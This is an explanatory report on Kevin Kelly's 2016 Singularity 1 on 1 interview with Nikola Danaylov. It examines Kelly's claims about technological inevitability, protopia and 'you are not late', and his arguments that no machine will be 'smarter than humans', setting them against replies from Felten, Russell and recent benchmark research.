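# Kevin Kelly's 2016 Singularity 1 on 1 interview: The Inevitable and his doubts about superintelligence

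## What was the interview, and what did it cover?

On 25 July 2016 Nikola Danaylov, a Bulgarian-born podcaster and futurist in Toronto, published a 90-minute interview with Kevin Kelly, the American writer who co-founded the technology magazine *Wired*. Kelly's new book, *The Inevitable*, prompted the interview. It was about twelve technological forces that he expected to shape the future. Danaylov's show, then called *Singularity 1 on 1* and now Singularity.FM, is named after the singularity, a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by self-improving AI, becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Kelly, by contrast, thinks the broad course of technology is predictable, and he doubts the runaway machine intelligence that many believers in the singularity expect.

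Danaylov posted the recording with a one-paragraph list of topics. The list doesn't quote either man, and no transcript appears to be public, so this report has to take Kelly's arguments from his dated writings and talks. The list also doesn't mention "you are not late", his phrase for the idea that technology is still near its beginning, so that has to come from the same sources.

### The guest and the host

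Kelly came to technology through the alternative press. From 1984 to 1990 he published and edited the *Whole Earth Review*, a journal of unorthodox technical news. During those years he also helped launch the WELL, one of the first online communities. He co-founded *Wired* in 1993, served as its executive editor for seven years and still holds the title Senior Maverick there. The economist Tyler Cowen introduced him in the 2023 Conversations with Tyler episode *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech*, calling him "extremely difficult to describe or introduce" and then listing his roles, including editor, photographer and conservationist.

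Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) is about decentralised systems, in which order emerges without anyone in charge. *What Technology Wants* (2010) presents a general theory of technology as one interconnected, evolving system, which Kelly calls the technium. *The Inevitable* (2016) is about the near future, and Penguin Random House's *Kevin Kelly* page lists it as a *New York Times* bestseller.

Kelly gave many interviews to promote *The Inevitable*. *Interviews*, the catalogue on his own site, lists five dated 25 July 2016, including Danaylov's, and dozens more from that summer. An author giving that many interviews explains the same ideas several times a week. Kelly's other statements from 2016 are therefore a fair guide to the views he brought to Danaylov's show, though not to what he said in answer to Danaylov's questions.

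Danaylov moved to Canada in 1998, studied politics, philosophy and economics at the University of Toronto, and earned a master's degree in political science at York University. His master's thesis was about security where human and machine intelligence meet. In 2011 he attended Singularity University, a training organisation that the inventor Ray Kurzweil co-founded. He often signs as "Socrates", a nickname that began as an insult when he was in the Bulgarian army. According to Singularity Weblog, the site that carries the podcast, he has recorded more than 300 conversations since 2009.

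Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast* page lists the Kelly interview as episode 200. A month after the interview, Danaylov said in a crowdfunding appeal that the show had 4 million views on YouTube and iTunes, and that he would probably have to stop if he raised less than $50,000. He kept the show going, and by May 2017 he was using the name Singularity.FM. Regular listeners would already have been familiar with scepticism like Kelly's. Earlier guests included the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in an episode titled "The Singularity Is A Religion for Geeks", and Noam Chomsky, who dismissed the Singularity as science fiction.

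### Singularity, superintelligence and intelligence explosion

Superintelligence is a kind of mind, an intelligence explosion is one process that might produce it, and the singularity is the break in history that might follow. People use the three terms loosely and often interchangeably.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Each generation of AI would speed up the development of the next. Good never used the word "singularity".

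Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the word "singularity" in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and stressed that nobody on this side could see past it. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. This intelligence might be a thinking computer, but a large network might also "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. A slightly changed version of the essay, one of the founding texts of the singularity, ran in winter 1993 in the *Whole Earth Review*, which Kelly had edited until three years before.

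Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where it means a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicted it would begin in 2045, and according to the introduction to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, recorded many years later, he still held to that year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition in 1997: an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. His later book *Superintelligence* words the definition slightly differently, as minds that greatly outperform the best current human ones "across many very general cognitive domains" (quoted in AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*). The word "general"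 matters because Kelly denies that humans or machines have general-purpose intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across very many kinds of task. If he is right, Bostrom's definition has a problem regardless of how soon such a mind could arrive.

*17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, a collection compiled by Danaylov (2012), shows how badly the definitions fit together. One entry reports a 2007 argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sorted the definitions into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky held that many of them conflict. For instance, Kurzweil extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman AI, which is hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing or Vinge's claim that prediction fails at that point. Kelly's entry defines the singularity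 as the point at which the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years, a definition based only on speed that doesn't mention machine intelligence. He was describing the idea there, not endorsing it.

### What the two men discussed

The list that Danaylov (2016), in *Kevin Kelly on The Inevitable*, published has fourteen items, and they fall into a few groups.

The largest group of topics concerns inevitability. Danaylov and Kelly discussed *What Technology Wants* and *The Inevitable*, whether technological evolution is inevitable and "teleological" (heading towards an end), determinism and free will, and Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. If technology has a direction of its own, it is unclear how much human choice can alter. Moore's Law is the usual test case because the trend held steady for decades,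 which some people attribute to a law of technology and others to chipmakers setting themselves a target and working to meet it.

A second group of topics is about AI. It covers "cognifying" (Kelly's word for adding AI to existing things and processes), general-purpose intelligence, and the dangers of AI. Danaylov words most of the items neutrally, such as "determinism and free will", but the one on general-purpose intelligence reads "why there is no such thing as general purpose intelligence", which is a position and almost certainly Kelly's. A year earlier, in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) had put "general purpose" in quotation marks when he argued that human intelligence fills only a small corner of the space of possible minds. The list doesn't show what either man thought about the dangers of AI.

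They also discussed singular and pluralist views of the future, the singularity and myth-making, and the choice between utopia, dystopia and "protopia", Kelly's term for a world that gets slightly better each year while producing new problems. The topic of singular and pluralist views may have come as much from Danaylov, the host, as from Kelly. Danaylov has since credited the novelist Karl Schroeder with breaking his habit of seeing the future through a single model, and an interview he gave in September 2016 already covered what he had learned from Schroeder.

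The Amish take up more of the list than a newcomer would guess. Kelly wears an Amish-style beard, and in *What Technology Wants* he wrote admiringly about how Amish communities decide together which tools to accept. Danaylov asked what others could learn from them, and Kelly predicted who will own farmland over the next 150 years, though the list doesn't include the prediction itself. The remaining, more personal items are Kelly's picture of himself as a "sharer and packager of ideas", his three most important lessons about life, technology and ethics, and the value of asking questions.

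### The conversations of 2010 and 2023

Danaylov has interviewed Kelly three times, and the singularity came up each time. The first interview, episode 12, appeared on 3 November 2010, about two weeks after Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*. Danaylov titled the episode "Technology Doesn't Want A Singularity". It ran for 45 minutes and covered religion, the Unabomber, AI, the singularity and the omega point. The omega point is the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's name for a final state of unity towards which he believed the universe was evolving.

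That title doesn't fit well with the text beneath it. Writing as Socrates (2010), in *Kevin Kelly*, Danaylov praised the book as perhaps the most optimistic and coherent defence of technology, and suggested that it might serve as an unofficial prequel to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. A reader could easily see it that way, since both authors describe technology as continuing a process that began with life. But Kelly does not share Kurzweil's conclusion, and by 2016 Danaylov's agenda included both the direction of technology and the making of myths. In the 2010 interview, the Skype video failed after six minutes. Danaylov joked that the technium was sabotaging Kelly's message and that the fault would give him an excuse to invite Kelly back, which he did nearly six years later.

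The third conversation, on 15 June 2023, again lasted 90 minutes. It was about *Excellent Advice for Living*, Kelly's collection of 450 modern proverbs. Most of its topics concerned wisdom, but they also included AI, the singularity, and whether AI, nuclear weapons or climate change threaten human existence. Danaylov (2023) recalled in *Kevin Kelly on Wisdom and Excellent Advice for Living* that when he began the show, people in his field believed utopia was within reach if governments would only leave inventors and markets alone. He now saw popular scepticism, "if not outright cynicism", instead, though he still introduced Kelly as a radical optimist.

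### What Danaylov thinks of the singularity

Danaylov's own position has changed considerably. An early Indiegogo fundraising profile describes him as a "singularitarian", a believer in the singularity. In 2012 he preferred Vinge's definition of the singularity because it combined self-improving superintelligence with a true break in history, but he admitted that people might be using the term to hide their ignorance. His 2017 book *Conversations with the Future* is the evidence closest in time to the Kelly interview. According to Mind Matters (2021), he sympathised in the book with people who fear a singularity, then offered reasons not to fear it, including immortality and freedom from biological limits.

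Four years later, Danaylov was much more pessimistic. In "The AI Story", Chapter 11 of an online book, he wrote that AI will probably match human intelligence in time and that "there is no reason why AI will stop there" (Danaylov, 2021). He argued that what happens next depends on the story AI inherits from its makers. A military laboratory would produce an AI that sorts people into allies and enemies, and a company would produce one that sees customers and products. If AI adopted humanity's belief in its own supremacy, it might treat people as people treat animals, which could lead to planetary war or extinction. He proposed plurality as the remedy because "a multiplicity is ethically better than a singularity" and also safer.

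The chapter offers little support for its claims. Danaylov cites no survey for what "most" experts believe and doesn't explain how an origin story would get into a machine and govern its conduct. He presents the whole book as a thought experiment. Mind Matters instead attacked the premise, calling it a "fatal error" to expect so much of AI. Kelly makes a similar complaint about believers in superintelligence, which suggests where he and Danaylov would disagree. Both like plurality, but Kelly treats it as a fact about minds, which come in many kinds, while Danaylov treats it as an ethical demand on whoever builds them.

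By July 2026, Danaylov was treating the singularity itself as a story. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (2026), he recalled that Kurzweil's book and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* had changed his life in 2006, and he credited the story, "not the graphs". He now rejects Kurzweil's account of a universe that passes through six epochs and finally wakes up. He sees it as creationism presented as science, with humanity as the chosen species and immortality as its heaven.

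He is equally critical of Silicon Valley's claim that the march of technology is inevitable, which he calls a prison. He argues partly from his own experience. Growing up behind the Iron Curtain, he saw that the same technology had served fascism, and later both socialism in the East and democracy in the West, so he concludes that the large choices are political. He does not name Kelly in this passage, and there is no evidence that he raised the objection with Kelly in these terms in 2016. The objection still applies to the title of Kelly's book, but whether it applies to the argument depends on how much Kelly takes to be inevitable.

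## What does Kelly mean by "inevitable" and "you are not late"?

Kelly thinks broad kinds of technology are inevitable, but not particular products, companies or rules, which is a much narrower claim than the title of his book suggests. In a 2016 interview, Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he compared technology to rain falling into a valley. Nobody can predict the path of a single drop, but every drop runs downhill. Similarly, he said, telephones and the internet were bound to come, but the iPhone and Twitter were not. This distinction partly answers Danaylov's later complaint that talk of inevitability is a prison, though Kelly still thinks we can't refuse a whole kind of technology for good.

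### The technium and its direction

In Kelly's theory, the technium includes laws, software and institutions as well as machines, because each depends on the others. For example, a chip factory needs a power station, and a modern power station needs chips. When Kelly writes that technology "wants" something, he means that the whole system has tendencies. In his 2016 TED talk, *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution*, he traced these tendencies to the physics and chemistry of wires, switches and electrons, which keep producing the same patterns.

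Kelly (2014) compared technology with biology in *The Technium*, a talk for the website Edge. An embryo develops through a fixed series of stages, while evolution involves accidental mutations. Kelly thinks much of the history of technology is like development, so on a thousand inhabited planets, pottery would generally come before electronics.

Kelly's best evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. If Bell had died young, the world would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country and knew the same telegraph industry, so their race shows that an invention becomes likely once its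 ingredients exist, not that the ingredients had to appear. Civilisations that had no contact with each other are a better test, and the results are mixed. Farming and writing arose several times, but the people of ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines and never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

Kelly's other main example is Moore's Law. In *What Technology Wants* he pointed out that computation had been getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades before Gordon Moore described the trend in 1965, including when machines ran on relays and vacuum tubes. This is a good reply to people who see only a self-fulfilling prophecy, because manufacturers can't have been working to a target that nobody had set. But each new generation of chips still had to be funded, and a trend that needs constant investment can stop when the investment stops.

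Kelly also makes much larger claims in his Cool Tools notice of his book *What Technology Wants*: nobody can ban a technology, no technology goes extinct, and people have a moral obligation to increase technology because it increases opportunities. Simultaneous invention supports none of these claims. Even a technology that is sure to arrive may be worth restricting once it is here.

### How much choice does that leave?

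Kelly's usual example of a choice people still have is the internet. He told Smithsonian Magazine that the internet was inevitable but its character was not, and that people had to decide whether it would be open or closed, neutral or not. He added that they could influence this only by using the technology. After the first fatal self-driving car crash in 2016, he expected calls for a ban and thought them mistaken, because human drivers kill about a million people a year. In the Edge talk, he said he had studied prohibitions and found that they only postpone a technology.

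However, a delay can be very valuable, since twenty years might give a society time to write laws or invent a safeguard. Some bans have also lasted. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all production of the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. Kelly could fairly answer that refrigeration is the inevitable kind of technology and those chemicals were only one version of it. But the example also shows how much a ban can achieve even within his scheme.

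Kelly sees the Amish as a model of how to choose technology well. In *What Technology Wants*, he described how they let a few eager members try a new tool while neighbours and bishops watch how it affects family and community life. The community then accepts it, refuses it or sets conditions. Many Amish will ride in a car but not own one, and some keep a shared telephone in a hut away from the house. They make these decisions together, based on experience, whereas most people decide alone whether to buy a phone.

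The Amish method supports Kelly's advice to try things before judging them. It fits less well with his advice to embrace the general trend, because a trial is only useful to the Amish if they can reject the technology afterwards. Kelly doesn't recommend their way of life to everybody. In the Cool Tools notice he says he wants to minimise the technology in his own life while maximising it for others, so that everyone can pick a small set of tools from a large pool. The Amish benefit from that pool but add little to it.

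### Can a forecast of kinds be wrong?

Kelly calls the telephone inevitable but not the iPhone. He drew this distinction when both already existed, and he gives no rule for how broad a category must be to count as inevitable. The iPhone looks like an accident if the category is "a telephone", but something very like it looks inevitable if the category is "a pocket computer with a touchscreen". A forecaster who can choose the category afterwards will rarely have to admit a mistake.

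One of his own recent examples illustrates the problem. In *Worldbuilding with Spatial Intelligence*, an August 2026 post on his blog, The Technium, Kelly discussed the Internet of Things, the old idea that every toaster and shoe would get a chip and an internet address. He candidly admitted that it "did not happen, as plausible as it sounds". He then predicted that AI and smart glasses would create a virtual version by scanning everything in sight, and that many objects would get real chips later, when chips cost almost nothing. Because the forecast has no date, no delay can prove it wrong.

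Kelly has since made a better forecast, one that can be proved wrong. In 2026 he bet the writer Craig Mod a round of gelato that robots would not beat the best human basketball players in a full regulation game by 2040. He thinks such robots are inevitable and doubts only the date. Under the terms, the robots can be no larger than professional players and must follow the normal substitution rules. If Kelly loses, he will have learned something about robots' batteries, motors or balance.

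In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, David Karpf, a social scientist who has studied *Wired*'s old issues, explains why that matters. He endorses what he calls Davies' Law, that people who make no predictions never know what should surprise them. He wasn't writing about *The Inevitable*, but the point applies to it, since Kelly's most instructive forecasts are the ones he got wrong. In the Edge talk, Kelly recalled that early writers on the Web, himself included to some extent, had expected better television, with thousands of channels for owners of horses or saltwater aquariums. They foresaw a new medium but missed that its users would make most of the content, so a forecast can get the kind of technology right and still leave out what matters most.

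Kelly now makes only modest claims for prediction. The Technium's *How to Future* (2022), which he last edited in February 2026, says that almost all predictions 25 or 50 years ahead will be wrong, and that the purpose of writing scenarios is to rehearse the future, so that people have already thought about what to do if one comes true. In *Predicting the Present*, a post of 21 September 2026, Kelly looked back at remarks that *Wired* printed between 1993 and 1998 and concluded that all predictions of the future are really predictions of the present. The remarks that had lasted best were those that described their own time most accurately. Edge's *Predicting the Present, First Five Years of Wired* (2010) had already carried the same conclusion in nearly the same words, so his view is not a recent response to AI.

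AI has still surprised Kelly. According to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*, when he reread *Out of Control* in 2026, he found that most of its science had barely advanced, but that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had "worked much better than anyone predicted".

If long-range forecasts nearly always fail, "inevitable" is more useful as advice than as prediction. The advice is to work on the details of a kind of technology instead of trying to prevent it. But this is good advice only if the forecast is right. People who stop opposing a technology because they wrongly believe it is inevitable give up a real chance to prevent it.

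### Cognifying

The twelve forces in *The Inevitable* are becoming, cognifying, flowing, screening, accessing, sharing, filtering, remixing, interacting, tracking, questioning and beginning. Kelly names them with verbs because they are continuing processes rather than finished inventions. His TED talk focuses mostly on cognifying, the tendency to make things smarter, which he calls one of the main trends of the next twenty years.

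Kelly compares the spread of AI to the spread of electricity. Before the Industrial Revolution, people made everything with human or animal muscle. Steam and fossil fuels then supplied what he calls artificial power, and the electrical grid carried it to any home or farm. A farmer could take a hand pump, add electricity and have an electric pump. Kelly expects the internet to distribute AI the same way, so that somebody can add it to the electric pump and get a smart pump. He expects a car with 250 horsepower to also have "250 minds". His formula for the next 10,000 start-ups was to take something and add AI, and he noted that Google was already selling AI at six cents for a hundred uses.

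Kelly expected many specialised kinds of mind because buyers want AI suited to a particular task, not a complete artificial person. A car, for example, needs AI that drives well and isn't distracted by unrelated worries. He also expected machines to take over tasks defined by efficiency, while people kept science, innovation, art and relationships, which involve many failed attempts and wasted time.

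Ten years later, Kelly's comparison with electricity looks good, since software companies now buy AI by the unit and build it into other products. His division of labour has not held up well, because machines can also make large numbers of attempts cheaply and have taken on inefficient work too. In posts from 2026, Kelly describes AIs that prove mathematical theorems and says he expects AI to speed up most scientific and technical fields.

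### Protopia

Kelly coined "protopia" in 2011 but says he first described it in full in *Protopia*, a July 2026 post. A protopian future gets one or two percent better each year. People barely notice the gain, because a world that is 51 percent good still contains an enormous amount of misery. But one percent a year, compounded over three centuries, multiplies the starting amount about twenty times. Kelly thinks roads, libraries, laws and medicine accumulated this way, and that people can see it only when they look back.

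Kelly thinks technology brings new problems along with its gains. Ships brought shipwrecks, cheap food brought obesity, and he expects AI, as the most powerful technology so far, to cause the greatest problems yet. New inventions address those problems and bring others. He argues that people still gain because each round leaves them with slightly more options. Three hundred years ago, most people could be farmers or farmers' wives, and perhaps blacksmiths or bakers. Their descendants can be chefs, mathematicians or web designers.

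Kelly thinks utopia is impossible because progress needs problems to overcome, and undesirable because what one person considers ideal would feel like a prison to someone else. Dystopia is possible, but he thinks people overrate its likelihood because there are more ways to break a thing than to build it, and because disasters make better films. The same outlook explains why he won't believe in "either heaven or hell", in the words of the subtitle of *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026).

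The weak point is the value he gives to choice. In the Edge talk he imagined the first stone hammer, which could build a shelter or kill a neighbour. Even if those uses cancel out, Kelly counts the new choice between them as a good in itself, which tips the balance slightly towards progress. This works for a hammer, because a murder with a hammer doesn't stop later progress. It doesn't obviously work for a weapon that could kill nearly everyone, where a single bad choice outweighs any number of extra options. Kelly partly grants this when he writes that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding, and names nuclear war as something that could. His optimism about the long run therefore depends on people preventing a few very large disasters, and a record of small yearly gains is little evidence of whether they will.

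### "You are not late"

If technology keeps creating options, a newcomer today has more of them than a pioneer had. Kelly made that case in *You Are Not Late* (2014), published on The Technium. It opens by inviting readers to envy an entrepreneur of 1985, when almost any dot-com name was available on request, customers expected little, and it was easy to be first. As late as 1994, a *Wired* writer found mcdonalds.com unclaimed, registered it, and couldn't get McDonald's to take it seriously.

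Kelly then considers the objection that, after thirty years, the internet feels full and one more small innovation would go unnoticed. He responds by looking another thirty years ahead. He predicts that people in 2044 will find that most of the products running their lives were invented after 2014, and that they will envy the entrepreneurs of 2014, who could pick almost any category and add AI to it. The present always feels more crowded than it looks in hindsight, so Kelly concludes that 2014 was the best time in history to begin.

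The version in *The Inevitable*, which HuffPost ran as an excerpt, is almost the same. Kelly changed 2014 to 2016 and added that the internet is still "becoming", to match the book's first chapter. People now look back from 2050, although the imaginary time machine still travels only thirty years. The TED talk applies the argument to AI. Kelly said that in 25 years people would say the audience of 2016 didn't have AI at all. He also said that the most popular AI product of 2036 had not yet been invented.

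That last forecast has a date, and it looks right so far. OpenAI, which was less than a year old when Kelly spoke, released ChatGPT more than six years later, in November 2022, and it quickly became the best-known AI product in the world. The "AI interfaces" he predicted in 2014 are now ordinary. Virtual-reality contact lenses and holodecks, rooms that simulate any place, are not, but the forecasts run to 2044 or 2050.

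Kelly's history is less reliable. Nobody could have opened a web shop in 1985, because the Web didn't exist, and the rules of the main American network largely barred commercial traffic until the early 1990s. Amazon opened in 1995 and Google started in 1998. These dates support his conclusion, since the people who did best started a decade or more after his golden age. His account also shows that an opportunity can look bigger in hindsight than it was.

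Hindsight also favours winners, because people remember the search engine that succeeded and forget the dozens that failed. The greybeards of 2044 will do the same. Even if most great products are still to come, a newcomer's odds of making one depend on how many others are trying and whether established companies get there first. The domain names were a real opportunity, but they ran out.

### Low barriers and expensive models

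The cost of leading AI models is the most serious challenge to Kelly's claim that barriers are low. Kelly himself said in 2026 that training a new model costs half a billion dollars, that the computing centres behind the best models cost tens of billions, and that very few organisations can afford this. But he had told entrepreneurs to add AI to things rather than build it, just as someone with an idea for an electric pump didn't need to own a power station. In his August 2026 post *A Billion Dollars*, he argued that the minimum capital for most creative or business projects had collapsed over the previous decade, though he acknowledged that a start-up making chips would need a lot of other people's money.

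The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a power company rarely competes with its customers, whereas a company that sells access to a general AI model can copy a popular product built on it or keep its best model for itself. Kelly acknowledged the danger of companies withholding their best models in *Most Improbable Agent of You*, a post from late 2026, but answered that AI is probably as centralised now as it will ever be. He estimates that better methods and better chips together halve the cost of a given level of ability every six or seven months. He therefore expects that a model as good as today's best will run on a device people own within a few years, and that an individual will be able to afford to train one from scratch within about a decade.

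The arithmetic works if the trend lasts. Ten years of halving at that pace would reduce half a billion dollars to between about $500 and $3,500. But as Kelly notes, the model would then be ten years out of date. He thinks cheap copies of old models will be good enough for 99 percent of most jobs. They still won't help anybody compete with the leading companies.

In 2014 Kelly had already said, citing BlackBerry as an example, that the forces that made Microsoft, Google and Facebook so large could undo them just as fast. All three are still among the most powerful companies in the world, and Google is one of the few that can afford to build a leading AI model.

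## Why does Kelly deny that a machine could be "smarter than humans"?

Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so nobody can rank minds in a single order and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He set out this view most fully nine months after the interview in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), an essay that *Wired*'s Backchannel section ran on 25 April 2017. He was answering the question that audiences asked him most often, which was whether AI would become so clever that it took everyone's jobs and resources and drove humanity extinct. A panel of nine prominent AI thinkers had recently agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. Kelly compared people who expect such a machine to the Pacific islanders who, after the Second World War, prayed for the aircraft to come back with more goods.

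Kelly's blog carries the essay under its subtitle, as The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He sets five claims against five assumptions that he thinks believers make without evidence:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
2. Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in another material.
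4. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs.

The last two are about runaway growth. The first three, if true, would count against a superior machine mind however slowly it arrived.

### Many abilities and no ladder

Kelly begins with a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that places minds along a single line from a small animal up to a genius. On such a graph intelligence resembles loudness, and it is easy to imagine turning it up past the genius. Kelly thinks this repeats the old mistake of seeing evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. He prefers a diagram by the biologist David Hillis that shows life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches and bacteria are on the rim beside humans because their ancestors have been reproducing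 successfully for just as long.

He then asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus. Zoologists have many measures of particular kinds of animal thinking but no single measure for ranking the animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician.

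The squirrel is better evidence for Kelly's view than Hillis's disk diagram is. The diagram shows ancestry, and two species that have evolved for the same length of time can still differ enormously in how well they solve problems.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had recently been a White House technology adviser, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He was willing to suppose that intelligence has many dimensions, but denied that this makes comparison meaningless. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder does each of these far better than Felten, so they are all better centre fielders than he is. In the same way, a mind that is better than another at every component of intelligence is smarter, even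 if there is no single scale for intelligence.

Some invented scores out of 100 show where Felten's reply works and where it doesn't.

| | Mathematics | Language | Social judgement | Average, equal weights | Average, social judgement 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine A | 80 | 75 | 65 | 73 | 70 |
| Machine B | 95 | 85 | 30 | 70 | 54 |

Machine A beats the human at all three abilities, so it ranks higher however they are weighted. Machine B is much better at two but much worse at the third, social judgement. If social judgement has a weight of *w* and the other two abilities share the rest equally, Machine B's average is 90 − 60*w*, while the human's is always 60. Machine B therefore ranks higher if social judgement counts for less than half of the total and lower if it counts for more. Kelly's argument holds for Machine B, whose rank depends on a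 choice of weights that the scores don't determine, but it fails for Machine A.

Kelly partly accepts this. He predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single industrial machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This is a forecast about which machines people will build, and it makes sense only if "better at everything" is a meaningful description.

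A commenter on Felten's post found a gap in the baseball comparison, because people know what skills a centre fielder needs but have no agreed list for intelligence. The longer the list, the harder it is for a machine to beat humans on every item. If Machine A scored below the human on a fourth ability, such as reading a friend's mood, it would be as hard to rank as Machine B.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Human Compatible* (2019) why this gap may not matter. He first made the same point as Felten, then argued that a machine doesn't need to beat humans at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" is therefore meaningless too, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. One species gains power over another by being better at the abilities that decide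 the outcome, such as planning and making tools. Machine B, with its poor social judgement, could still be dangerous if the contest depended on engineering. Even if Kelly is right that some minds have no overall ranking, that is little reason to feel safe.

### Do abilities rise together?

A single scale can be useful even if intelligence has many parts, as long as the parts tend to rise and fall together. In humans they do to some extent. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. Psychologists keep finding the correlation but still disagree about its cause. Felten took no side in that debate and warned against assuming machines would follow the human pattern.

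Machines did not follow this pattern when Russell was writing. In another 2019 essay, he agreed that IQ meant nothing for AI, because a search engine couldn't play chess and the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't answer search queries. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have changed this. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on twelve tests and found that models that scored high on one tended to score high on the rest.

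Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a similar pattern using principal component analysis, a method that looks for the few underlying scores that best account for many results. The main score reflected general capability. The next separated out models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and images. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it.

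These findings count against Kelly's view that abilities vary largely independently, though not decisively. A company that spends more on computing power and data usually improves its model at nearly everything, so a common factor may reflect budget more than any single intelligence. The models are also similar to one another and learned from much the same text. Adding calculators and chess engines to the sample would weaken the correlation.

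Kelly's view is more convincing when two systems perform about equally well overall. Suppose two leading models have the same average across many benchmarks, but one is stronger at mathematics and the other at long tasks with tools. Someone choosing a research assistant by the average could easily pick the wrong one, because the average doesn't show which model is better at the work the job requires.

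A single number is more helpful when the models are far apart in ability. A current model is better than one from 2020 at almost everything, so the weight given to each ability hardly matters, but it can matter a great deal when comparing two leading models.

### Can one mind be good at everything?

Kelly's second claim is that no design can be best at everything. He argues that engineers already know "you cannot optimize every dimension". A Swiss Army knife does many jobs but none very well, and Kelly likewise expects specialised minds to outperform one that tries to do everything. He thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, because it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and that people expect to build a general machine because they mistake their own intelligence for a general kind.

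Kelly's view has some mathematical support. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others, so no method is best for everything. But "every possible problem" includes a vast number that have no pattern and that nobody needs to solve. Real problems share regularities such as cause and effect, physical laws and human language. General-purpose intelligence only requires doing well across a very wide range of tasks, not every conceivable one, and a system can do that by learning these regularities.

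Trade-offs also matter most when resources are fixed. A larger model can get better at chemistry and law at the same time, and practice at one skill can help with another. Kelly compares the general machine with a specialised one, but "smarter than humans" compares it with people. A generalist could lose to the best specialised AI in every field and still beat every human expert, just as a modern phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera but better ones than most digital cameras of the 1990s.

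Within a few years, language models had weakened Kelly's comparison with a Swiss Army knife. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that one general model had passed a simulated bar exam and earned the top grade on an Advanced Placement biology exam, without training specifically for either. People used the same model to write letters and software. But exam questions are well defined, and deciding which questions are worth asking is a different skill. A specialised system might also still be cheaper or more accurate in its own field.

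Kelly has noticed the same breadth himself. In *Slop Style*, a post from late 2026, he admires music videos that AI agents make out of scientific papers. He counts five kinds of expertise in them: the science, composing, writing lyrics, choreography and cinematography. Few people could attempt the combination, so he calls it "a job for a superhuman". He also expects a single AI to make feature films, which people have to make in teams.

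He still defends the trade-off for robots. When he explained his basketball bet on The Technium, he wrote that it isn't very hard to build a machine that is excellent at shooting, sprinting, jumping or dribbling, but it is difficult to combine these skills without giving up too much of each. He expects that a robot good enough to beat professionals would be useless at volleyball, and that shops, kitchens and hospices will each get their own kind. The trade-off argument is more convincing for bodies than for minds. A robot has one set of limbs and a limited battery, but a general model that is poor at long multiplication can gain the specialist's strength by running a calculator program.

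### Human thought in silicon

Kelly's third claim concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing developed in 1936. The thesis holds that a simple idealised computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following step-by-step rules. Many believers in the singularity conclude that if thinking is a kind of computation, a silicon machine can do it as well as a brain can.

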